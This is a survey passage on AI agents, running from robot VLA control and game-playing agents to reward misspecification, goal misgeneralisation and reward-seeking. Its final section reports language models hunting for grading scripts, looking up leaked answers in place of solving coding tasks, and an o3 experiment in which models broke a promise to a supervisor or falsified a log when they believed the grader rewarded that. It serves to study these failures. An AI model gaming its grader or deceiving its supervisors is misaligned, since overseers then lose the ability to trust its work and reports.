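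The robot may also include parts that learned from reward. *CLIFT* (2026) uses a VLA to control a humanoid robot. The VLA sets target angles for the arm and hand joints, along with a walking speed and direction, for the next 1.6 seconds. A second controller, trained by RL, keeps the robot balanced and computes the commands for every joint. Whether reward shaped this agent depends on whether "the agent" means the VLA or the whole control system. Usage varies on this too. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) refers in its subtitle to "hierarchical VLA agents", which suggests that the agent is the combination.

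### How well the current systems work

When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that the model's dexterity still lagged. The company released version 2.5 on 10 November. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, this newer vision-language-action model can control robots from tabletop arms to full humanoids.

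DeepMind tested it on more than 200 physical tasks, including serving food with tongs and tying a bow on a gift box. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), gives the improvement in success rate over an earlier model as 30% to 100%, depending on the type of task. Individual tasks varied more widely. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists three of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
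|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

DeepMind also tried the system on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A Gemini Robotics-ER model kept track of the work while version 2.5 moved the arms and hands, and together they succeeded 96% of the time. 凤凰网 points out that DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts this covered or how long they took. The trial therefore shows that the robot can do the job, but not whether it can do it fast enough for the line.

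Success rates are hard to compare between papers. Three papers from August and September 2026 tested π0.5 on physical robots alongside a new system.

| Paper | Test | π0.5 | New system |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LM-X* (2026) | Seven tasks on four kinds of robot, 20 trials each | 36.4% | 73.5% |
| *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) | Four tasks | 61.4% | 75.1% |
| *GlanceWAM* (2026) | One-arm and two-arm tasks such as stacking cups, 50 trials each | 69.6% | 79.2% |

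The same model, π0.5, scored almost twice as well in one test as in another. The robots and tasks differed, as did the demonstrations researchers used to adapt the model beforehand. In each case, the developers of the new system also designed the test. The title of a 2026 paper on evaluating VLAs, *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, fairly describes the problem. Comparisons within a single test are more informative. In *GlanceWAM*, for example, both models learned from the same 50 demonstrations of each task. The new model did better, although it had started from a model trained on internet video and had seen no other robot data.

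None of these three tests measured what a VLA can do with a new task without being adapted first. Adapting a model before use is also normal commercial practice. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a service in which customers upload their own data and fine-tune a model before using it. A sentence can tell a robot which task to do, but often only after people have shown it how to do that task or a similar one.

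### Adding reward after imitation

Imitation has two well-known weaknesses. A small error can put the robot in a situation no demonstrator encountered, where it is likely to make a larger error. The robot can also at best do as well as the people it copies, including in speed. Amin and colleagues tried to overcome both weaknesses by letting the robot practise. Their model π∗0.6 is a version of π0.6 that also learns from reward, using a method called RECAP.

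Each round of practice works as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the images and the instruction how many steps remain before the robot succeeds.
3. For each action, the program calculates the advantage, which is how much better things went than the value function had predicted.
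4. The VLA trains on all the data, good and bad, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" added to its input. The program always marks the expert's corrections as positive.

The reward is −1 for every step, except that the last step earns 0 after a success and a large penalty after a failure. Suppose the value function predicts 40 more steps. Ten steps later it predicts 25, so the robot has used 10 steps to get 15 steps closer. The advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5. If the robot had dropped the cup and the prediction had risen to 60, the advantage would have been −10 − 60 + 40 = −30. (The real system rescales the predictions and marks an action as positive only if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task.)

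When the robot is running, its input can include "Advantage: positive", which prompts the VLA to produce the kind of action that previously turned out better than expected. The VLA still learns by predicting recorded actions. Reward affects it only through the label, which works much like an additional goal.

Human raters counted a double espresso as a success if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. The limit was 500 seconds for folding a button-up shirt and 600 for assembling, labelling and stacking a cardboard box. On the espresso and shirt tasks, RECAP more than doubled the number of successes per hour and cut the failure rate by about half or more. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The results support Amin and colleagues' case for practice, although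 the robot practised each task separately and needed people to label every attempt. Physical Intelligence has built a newer model, which *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) calls "steerable".

*Achieve What You Imagined* reports a similar gain from a different method. Its robot follows visual plans, which are pictures of what should happen, supplied by the system itself. After imitation alone, the robot succeeded in 43.4% of trials, averaged over the four tasks. After RL with feedback from a world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions, it succeeded in 75.1%. The largest gain was on a task with a cup, from 33.3% to 83.3%. Learning from a world model needs less practice on the physical robot, but *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a policy may exploit the model's errors to get inflated returns. Testing the policy on a physical robot, as in this case, guards against mistaking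 those returns for real success.

If an agent has to learn from reward, π∗0.6 qualifies and π0.6 does not, although both can fold a shirt when given the same sentence. They differ in their training, and a user might notice only that π∗0.6 is faster and fails less often. Even π∗0.6 does not learn while it works. As *Physical AI* explains, RECAP alternates between collecting data and updating the model, so the robot runs a fixed policy between updates, as DQN did when DeepMind measured its scores.

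### What an instruction leaves out

The instruction "Fold the T-shirt" doesn't specify which way the collar should face. In Amin and colleagues' standard laundry test, a T-shirt had to end up folded and on a stack in the corner of the table. In a stricter version, the collar also had to face up every time. They used this version to study whether RL could stop the robot from leaving the collar face down. The instruction didn't rule out this fault, so someone had to notice it and write a stricter test.

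Imitation and RL fill such gaps differently. An imitator tends to do what its demonstrators did, so if they always left the collar up, it probably will too, even if nobody mentioned collars. Reward maximisation doesn't favour a habit that adds no reward. With a penalty for every step, a robot might drop the red block into the bin from a height because lowering it takes longer. This is one reason to begin with imitation and keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour during RL, as RECAP does. The designer also has to list which outcomes count as failures, as Amin and colleagues did for spilled coffee.

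A user may care about the route as well as the result. If there is an open laptop between the block and the bin, the arm should probably go round it. In *Learning to Execute*, Schubert, Driess and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated robot a rough plan as input instead of just a goal. Two plans can lead to the same goal by different routes, and the policy can learn to behave differently for each. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and rewards of at most 0.5 for staying near the plan and moving along it. It could therefore leave a plan that turned out to be wrong, but this also means that a plan that goes round the laptop makes a collision less likely without ruling it out.

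Some instructions are ambiguous. If there are two red blocks on the table, "the red block" doesn't identify which one the user means. A planner could ask, but a VLA that only produces movements has to pick one, and its choice may depend on something as arbitrary as which block was usually nearer in the demonstrations. The π0.6 model accepts extra text about how to carry out a task, but that only helps if the user has already noticed what the request left out.

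An instruction can also leave out its purpose, so a harmful request may look like an ordinary one. Alongside Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind released a test of this with hundreds of harmful prompts disguised as normal requests. According to 凤凰网, Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, compared with 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. Neither figure is for Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moves the robot's arms.

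## Video games: from maximising a score to following instructions

Failure in a video game has almost no consequences, whereas a robot learning to make espresso spills coffee, wears out its joints and needs somebody to judge each attempt. A researcher can run many copies of a game at once and restart any of them from a saved position. Games also run fast. In XLand, a 3D game world from DeepMind, each agent trained on about 50,000 steps, or nearly two hours of play, every second. Some games, such as the platform game CoinRun, generate new levels, so a researcher can check whether an agent has learned to play or only memorised the levels it saw.

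Many games also have a score, which is a convenient reward. DQN learned Atari games from the score, and in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) concludes that this early work showed AI could master any game "given a clear objective and enough training".

The objective is separate from the game world, though. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo et al., 2026) divides an MDP into an environment (the states, actions and transition probabilities) and a task (the reward, starting position, discount factor and rule for when an attempt ends). The same maze can therefore be used for many tasks, such as finding the exit or patrolling the corridors. Atari games come with a task, but in open-world games such as Minecraft, players mostly choose their own. *SIMA 2* (Google DeepMind's SIMA Team,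 2025) points out that the environment in such a game gives an agent no clear reward, so researchers have to decide what the agent should pursue and how to measure its progress.

### XLand: goals as logical statements

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand to train one agent on a huge range of games. Each world is a walled landscape of floors and ramps, with up to three players and some coloured cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs. Each player has a goal and can't see the other players' goals.

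A goal is a logical statement about players, objects and floors. It is built from conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent", that are either true or false at any moment. Conditions joined by "and" form an option, and options joined by "or" form the goal. For example, a player's goal might be:

(hold a purple sphere **and** be near a yellow sphere) **or** (be near a yellow sphere **and** see an opponent **and** the opponent is not holding the yellow sphere)

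Let φ(s) be 1 if a condition is true in state s and 0 if it is false. The reward on each step is then

r(s) = max over options [ min over the option's conditions φ(s) ]

The minimum is 1 only if every condition in the option is true, and the maximum is 1 if all the conditions in at least one option are true. A game lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Without the discount, an agent that takes 200 steps to satisfy its goal and keeps it satisfied until the game ends scores 700.

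This scheme works well for goals that involve maintaining a state, because the reward continues for as long as the statement is true. It can also express competitive games. In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is to stay out of the seeker's sight. Like the conditions in Craftax, though, XLand's goals can't specify an order of events.

The agent is a neural network that receives an image from its player's viewpoint, readings about anything it is holding, and its goal. The training algorithm uses the reward to adjust the network, but the agent doesn't receive the reward, so during play it has to judge from what it observes whether its goal is currently true.

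### Choosing tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

With about 200 conditions to choose from, goals made of three options with three conditions each number more than 10¹⁸. An untrained agent would learn nothing from most of them. Stooke and colleagues' program therefore generated tasks at random and tested each one before using it, with ten games by the agent and ten by a player that moved at random. It kept a task only if:

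- the agent rarely got a high score, so there was still something to learn;
- the agent usually beat the random player, so its actions made a difference;
- the random player did badly.

One possible setting would reject a task if the agent scored above 450 in even one of its ten games. The program trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and periodically replaced weaker agents with modified copies of stronger ones. The tasks therefore became harder as the agents improved.

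Training ran through five generations, with each new generation first learning from the best agent of the previous one. In the first two, the agent was rewarded alternately for making its goal true and for making it false again. This encouraged exploration, whereas under the ordinary reward an agent whose goal is already true has a reason not to touch anything.

The final test consisted of 11,746 tasks that the agent had not trained on. It scored on 95% of the test games, and Stooke and colleagues found that the rest were impossible, mostly because they required making an opponent hold an object or stand on a particular floor. Scoring required only one rewarded step out of 900, so a stricter measure compared the agent's score with an estimate of the best achievable, based on other trained agents. The final agent reached at least 82% of this estimate in nine-tenths of the games, up from 23%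 for the best second-generation agent, but neither measure compares the agent with people.

The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 out of a possible 900. One world had no ramp to the upper floor, a layout that could not occur in training. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. It may have got lucky and then quickly recognised that the slab could serve as a ramp, since Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may simply throw things about when it is stuck.

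Another task rewarded the agent whenever it was not holding a sphere and the sphere was not touching the floor at the bottom of a slope. The fourth-generation agent repeatedly lifted and dropped the sphere, collecting rewards while it fell. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and blocked its way down, which satisfied the same logical statement for longer and was presumably what the designers intended.

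### Two ways to play Minecraft

XLand's goals are precise because its designers could check every condition against the state of the simulation. Most people would rather describe a Minecraft task in words, but there is no obvious way to test whether an agent has completed an instruction like "build a cosy cottage".

*MineDojo* (2022) provides thousands of Minecraft tasks in ordinary language, along with a large collection of YouTube videos, wiki pages and Reddit posts about the game. It uses the videos and their transcripts to train MineCLIP, a model that scores how well a short clip of play matches a sentence. If the task is to shear a sheep, a clip that looks like shearing should score higher than one of an empty field. A policy then learns by RL with this score as its reward. The score replaces a hand-written success test, but it depends on how the play looks, so a policy might earn some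 reward without completing the task.

*Voyager* (2023) trains no policy at all. It uses GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, in a repeating process:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the player's possessions and surroundings and proposes a task, such as making a stone pickaxe.
2. It writes a short program to carry out the task.
3. The program runs in the game, and GPT-4 revises it in light of any errors.
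4. A separate request asks GPT-4 whether the task has succeeded. If so, the program goes into a library of skills for later use.

Voyager kept discovering new items without human help, and it could use its library for unfamiliar tasks in a new world.

| | MineDojo's learned policy | Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the task | The researcher | GPT-4, under a general instruction to discover diverse things |
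| How it acts | One game action at a time | By running programs |
| Feedback | A number from the video model | Error messages, game information and GPT-4's verdict |
| What changes with experience | The policy's weights | The library of programs |
| What "the agent" refers to | The trained policy | GPT-4, its prompts, the library and the connecting code |

The difference in the last row matters when deciding whether a system learns. GPT-4's weights stay fixed, so Voyager learns only if the library counts as part of the agent. In that case, deleting the library would erase what the agent had learned. Voyager also fits Colas and colleagues' description of an autotelic agent quite well, since it proposes its own goals and judges its own success. It isn't an agent in RL's sense because it doesn't learn by maximising a reward.

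### SIMA: the screen, a keyboard and a mouse

Voyager's programs depend on a software library written for Minecraft, so they would not work in another game. Google DeepMind's SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) instead receives an instruction and the image on the screen, and it produces keyboard and mouse actions, as a human player would. It has no access to the game's code or internal state, so in principle the same agent can play any game that people play with a screen, keyboard and mouse.

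The first version of SIMA, from March 2024, learned mainly by imitating people. According to Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), which announced its successor, it learned over 600 skills, such as "turn left" and "climb the ladder". *One Agent, Many Environments* reports that judges assessed it on nearly 1,500 instructions. In the space-exploration game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, while the people whose play supplied its training data succeeded 60% of the time. It also succeeded more than 1.5 times as often as versions trained on a single game, which suggests that practice in one game helped in others. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024), the original paper, reports that it still lacked many skills and could not do many tasks.

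SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's Gemini model. It periodically receives a new frame of video and writes text that a program converts into key presses, mouse movements or remarks to the user. It can also write out its reasoning before acting. When asked to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one and walked there.

Most of SIMA 2's training data came from people. In some sessions, one person watched the screen and gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it led to. After learning to imitate this data, SIMA 2 was trained with RL, which rewarded it for completing tasks and answering questions about the game. Moufarek and Bolton present SIMA as an agent that follows instructions "rather than optimizing for a high score". That describes how people use it, but SIMA 2's training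 included maximising a reward, with a separate test of success for each instruction.

### How SIMA 2 compares with people

The SIMA Team used three kinds of test.

| Test | What decides success | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The environment's internal state, such as the position of a cube | Research environments |
| Programmatic | Text on the screen, pixel colours or the agent's own key presses | Commercial games |
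| Human | Five people who watch a video of the attempt | Tasks that no simple program can check |

Only the test, not the agent, can access the internal state. Some of the programmatic tests also require the success message to stay on the screen for several seconds, or limit what the agent may do after finishing. An agent therefore fails these tests if it reaches the right menu by chance and then moves on.

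In the games it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. *Google's SIMA 2 agent uses Gemini to reason and act*, a news report, gives success rates on complex tasks of 31% for the first SIMA and 71% for people. If those figures come from the same tests, doubling the first SIMA's rate would give SIMA 2 about 62%. SIMA 2 fell furthest behind people in areas such as combat. Hunting a deer in the Viking game Valheim, for example, means creeping up from downwind, striking quickly, and chasing the deer if it bolts.

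The time limits made the comparison somewhat unfair to people. Some tasks allowed only three seconds, and human players often failed because they weren't yet paying attention or were fumbling with the controls. They did better when the SIMA Team removed the limits.

Games outside the training set were much harder. SIMA 2 succeeded at least once on 26 of 50 kinds of Minecraft task from MineDojo, compared with two for the first SIMA. People who were new to the game succeeded on roughly 19% of first attempts at a sample of these tasks, and on 32% in ASKA, a Viking game. The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing people with the agent, because people tended to run out of time while the agent tended to search in the wrong places. People also improved within two or three tasks, after which they no longer counted as beginners.

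Ordinary Gemini models, which had the same controls but no training on gameplay, did very badly. Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. General knowledge about objects such as campfires evidently wasn't enough to let a model walk to them. Training on gameplay also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 8% on a coding test, 15% on a mathematics test and 20% on a science test. The SIMA Team calls this a minor regression, which seems to understate the science result.

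### A reward for games that have none

SIMA 2 can also practise in a new game without human examples. One Gemini model suggests a task that looks achievable, SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts. The open-world game has no score of its own, but the second model supplies one for any task that someone can describe in words.

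SIMA 2 at first passed the success threshold on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks in ASKA. After several rounds of practice it passed on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience. However, the model that graded these results also supplied the reward in training, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do whatever that model scored highly. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, a person told the agent step by step how to advance through ASKA. After practice it got much further than before, building a shelter within an hour.

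The SIMA Team lists long tasks as a weakness of SIMA 2. The system has to respond quickly, so it can keep only a short stretch of recent play in memory.

### Game agents in 2026

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Many newer systems don't rely on visual input alone. *Buddy*, the agent in *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), reads the game's internal state and sends it commands, looking at the screen only when the state doesn't explain what is happening. This suits playtesting because developers can easily give an agent access to their game's state.

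A model's score in a game depends partly on the controls it is given. In one example from *GameWorld* (2026), the same model played the same Mario-style game once with raw key presses and once with higher-level actions, and the two runs went differently.

The first AI agents to complete Minecraft from start to finish without human intervention also used high-level controls. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four copies of a Google model into a new world with a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon. Each copy controlled a player by writing programs with Mineflayer, a standard software library, and the four coordinated through the game's chat and a shared memory. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

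They wrote 2,783 programs, or about one every 35 seconds. They had iron tools after 14 minutes but spent about half of the run on the final fight. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* reports that they eventually stacked dirt to reach the crystals that heal the dragon, and estimates that running the models cost $520.

Voyager had a procedure for choosing tasks and a library for storing skills. Faldor and colleagues gave their models no plan or roles, and the models divided up the work themselves. For instance, one gathered supplies while another worked out how to deal with the crystals. The models did more of what Voyager had relied on surrounding code to do. But this was one run on the Easy setting, and it doesn't show that the model could have won using only what was on the screen, as SIMA would have had to.

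The players also died 605 times. The instruction didn't mention dying, so deaths mattered only insofar as they delayed the win.

Other work has focused on the environments where agents practise. *Player-1* (2026) trains a game-playing agent on synthetic experience. Google DeepMind tested SIMA 2 in worlds that its Genie 3 model generated on demand, and *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a successor to Genie 3 with more advanced physics and sound. Moufarek and Bolton plan to use an offline copy of EVE Online, a space game whose players run their own economy and alliances. An agent there might have to plan over weeks or months, far longer than SIMA 2's memory covers.

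### Smallville: characters without a score

In *Generative Agents*, Park and colleagues (2023) filled a game world called Smallville, a small town in the style of The Sims, with 25 characters controlled by a language model. The characters make breakfast, go to work and chat with their neighbours. The game has no way to win, and the aim was for the characters to behave believably.

Each character starts with a short description of its job, personality and relationships. The program around the language model then does three things:

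- It records everything the character observes in a running list of memories. When the character has to act, the program retrieves the memories that are most recent, important and relevant to the situation.
- From time to time, it asks the model to draw broader conclusions from these memories, such as that a neighbour is devoted to his research. It stores the conclusions as new memories.
- It has the model write a plan for the day and revise it when something unexpected happens.

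The researchers gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over the next two days, the characters passed on invitations, asked one another to go and turned up together at the right time. The researchers didn't reward them for this or train a policy to organise parties. The language model had already been trained, but not on life in Smallville, and its weights didn't change during the simulation.

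To evaluate the characters, the researchers interviewed them about their memories, plans and opinions, and asked people to rank the answers by believability. Believability differs from success, because a character who forgets a party might be more convincing than one who never forgets anything, whereas an XLand agent that forgot its goal would score lower.

A Smallville character is an agent in the broad sense. It also has something like Franklin and Graesser's "own agenda", although that agenda depends on a description the researchers wrote. It lacks a reward to maximise, which is the essential part of an agent in RL. The word "agent" in the paper's title also has an older meaning from social simulation, a simulated person. In that tradition, a character whose only goal is to get through the day would still be an agent.

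## Why the training reward and the agent's goal can differ

In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Suppose a designer uses RL to train an agent to play it, with a reward of 10 for the coin. "The agent's goal" could then mean any of three things:

- **What the designer wants:** the agent should collect the coin, wherever it is.
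- **What the reward pays for:** the agent earns 10 when it touches the coin in a training level.
- **What the trained policy pursues:** this is the outcome that its behaviour tends to bring about, including in levels unlike those it trained on.

"The agent's goal" can mean what the designer wants, what the training reward measures, or what the learned policy pursues. These coincide when an agent works well, but the reward can differ from what the designer wants, and the policy can pursue something other than what the reward measures. Some goals are impossible to express as a Markov reward, but both differences also occur with goals as simple as collecting a coin.

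### A reward that pays for the wrong thing

A well-known example of a mistaken reward comes from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game's score depends on hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more on average than human players.

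The learning algorithm worked properly here, since the policy earned a high reward, so the fault was in how the reward was defined. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, describes a common source of such faults. A reward often mixes what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help to achieve it. Hitting targets normally goes with getting round the course, but the score rewarded hitting them as an end in itself.

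The CoinRun designer could make the same mistake by adding 1 point each time the character jumps over an enemy, to encourage progress. If the enemy stayed alive, an agent could jump back and forth over it and earn more than the coin's 10 points after eleven jumps, ignoring discounting.

### CoinRun: the right reward and the wrong goal

The ordinary CoinRun reward doesn't have this fault, because the agent receives it only for reaching the coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it to show that a correct reward isn't enough to ensure that an agent learns the intended goal. They trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still got past the enemies and obstacles, but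 generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what earns the reward. An agent that got stuck or ran into the first enemy would instead have lost capability. A designer can distinguish goal misgeneralisation from the boat's behaviour by checking the reward, because the boat earned a high reward by doing the wrong thing, whereas the CoinRun agent's reward fell when the coin moved.

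The success rate alone may not reveal the problem, because an agent can reach the coin without pursuing it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on preventing this failure, an agent trained on 100,000 levels still collected the moved coin in 59.13% of the test levels. But a program that switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind the agent.

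In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent earned the same reward whether its goal was to reach the coin or the end. Which goal it learned depended on the network's design and the learning algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are simpler than the intended one or that provide more frequent feedback. Moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, although a designer would first have to realise that the coin's position mattered.

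Other experiments produced similar results. The first three in the table are from Langosco and colleagues, and the last is from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022).

| What earned reward in training | What changed in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a piece of cheese, always in the top right corner of a maze | The cheese could be anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
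| Reaching a yellow line | The maze contained a yellow gem and a red line | Usually went to the gem (89% of the time) |
| Opening chests, when keys were scarce | Keys were plentiful and chests scarce | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Collecting apples and avoiding monsters, in attempts of 25 steps | Attempts lasted 200 steps, long enough to destroy the monsters | Went on collecting shields it no longer needed, at the expense of apples |

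In the second experiment, the training reward was consistent with the designer caring about either the colour or the shape, so it isn't obvious what the agent should have done.

Even "go right" is only a hypothesis about what the CoinRun agent pursues. The agent has two trained parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward is to come. The critic gave high values to screens near the end wall, and a coin made no noticeable difference. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. An actor heading for the wall should have stopped there, but this one went straight through in all 114 cases, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

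Shah and colleagues count such an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents that goal internally. This lets them avoid claiming that the agent "really" wants anything. More formal measures of goal pursuit exist, but theirs is enough to show that the policy is no longer doing what earns reward.

### How earlier goals persist

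Many systems learn several tasks in sequence, so their behaviour may depend on more than the latest reward. Brown and Young studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using 108 agents in small mazes. Twelve learned to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross. The other 96 then learned to reach a second kind or, in some cases, trained further on the first. Brown and Young tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, including some with unfamiliar shapes or colours, and recorded which object it reached first.

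Although these agents had never had to choose between two objects, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and a preference from the first stage often persisted through the second.

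Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the current goal to a fixed level and then stops. Suppose that level is 4, every feature starts at 0, and training splits any increase equally between colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
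| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

After the first stage, a black cross is already worth 2 because of its shape. The second stage has to add only 2 more, so black ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. Red keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Given a red ring and a black ring, this agent would choose the red one about 2.7 times as often, although its most recent goal was black. (The ratio is e to the power of the difference in value, which is 1.)

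In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect another. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to matter less than which goals the training included. All the agents used the same type of network and the same learning algorithm, and Brown and Young ran each training sequence only once. Still, the results suggest that a CoinRun agent that first learned to run right might keep some of that tendency after further training with the coin in other places.

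### Turner's argument: reward shapes the policy

In 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reward is a signal that changes an agent's policy, and that the agent need not come to value the signal itself. He concluded that it is generally a mistake to assume a trained agent wants reward, although Sutton and Barto's account of RL makes that assumption natural.

The basic update in policy-gradient RL, the family of methods Turner had in mind, shows why:

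change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights, α is a small step size and G is the return that followed action a in state s. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The return determines how far the weights move, but the policy doesn't need to receive it as an input or predict it.

Suppose an untrained CoinRun agent happens to jump over an enemy, run right and touch the coin. The update strengthens whatever processing in the network led to those moves, such as detecting the enemy or the open ground ahead. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were part of that processing.

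Training selects policies that earn a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these policies need not seek reward. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, such as touching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. Evolution similarly selected for leaving descendants, but, as Langosco and colleagues also point out, people tend to care more about food and love than about having as many children as possible.

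Turner reserves the term "reward optimiser" for an agent that reliably chooses reward over the task when it can't have both. In CoinRun, such an agent would ignore an unrewarded coin and press a switch that added 10 to its reward. The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained would presumably run past both the coin and the switch.

An experiment in Shah and colleagues' paper supports Turner more directly, because the agent could observe its own reward. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that always used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and was penalised repeatedly, scoring worse than if it had stood still.

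The argument is weaker for agents that plan. A system that predicts the reward from each possible action and picks the action with the highest prediction is designed to seek predicted reward. Turner's claim was also about what training usually produces, so it doesn't rule out a policy that learns to seek reward.

### The case that capable models seek reward

An agent trained only on CoinRun can do well by running right. If it were also trained on boat racing and programming, it would need either a different habit for each task or a general strategy of working out what earns reward and doing that. *Physics of RL* suggests that training on varied tasks may favour the general strategy, if what the agent learns in one task carries over to others. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that needs no elaborate reasoning to support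 it.

Unlike the CoinRun network, which started with no concept of reward, a language model has been trained on text about rewards, graders and hidden tests before RL starts. It may therefore reason about them early in RL, and the updates can strengthen that reasoning. Turner has since accepted this point and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doubts that ordinary RL will produce a reward optimiser in the strict sense.

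There is plenty of evidence that language models engage in reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models search for grading scripts during tests and reason about what the grader wants. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models difficult tasks from large software projects, with the existing solutions removed. Nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks.

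This doesn't yet show that the models want reward. Gui attributes the behaviour to a shortcut that worked in earlier training, when the answers were available. If so, looking for a leaked answer is a habit, like running right. The boat also exploited its score, and we can explain that without assuming it had a concept of scoring.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried to distinguish reward-seeking from other motives by changing what models believed about their graders. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its RL training, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. The documents never described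 how an AI had behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

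The late version had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents. The largest effect therefore came from making it believe that the grader rewarded honesty, even though the same documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring task completion. Beliefs about the grader also affected the late version much more than the early one in a second test, which involved falsifying a log.

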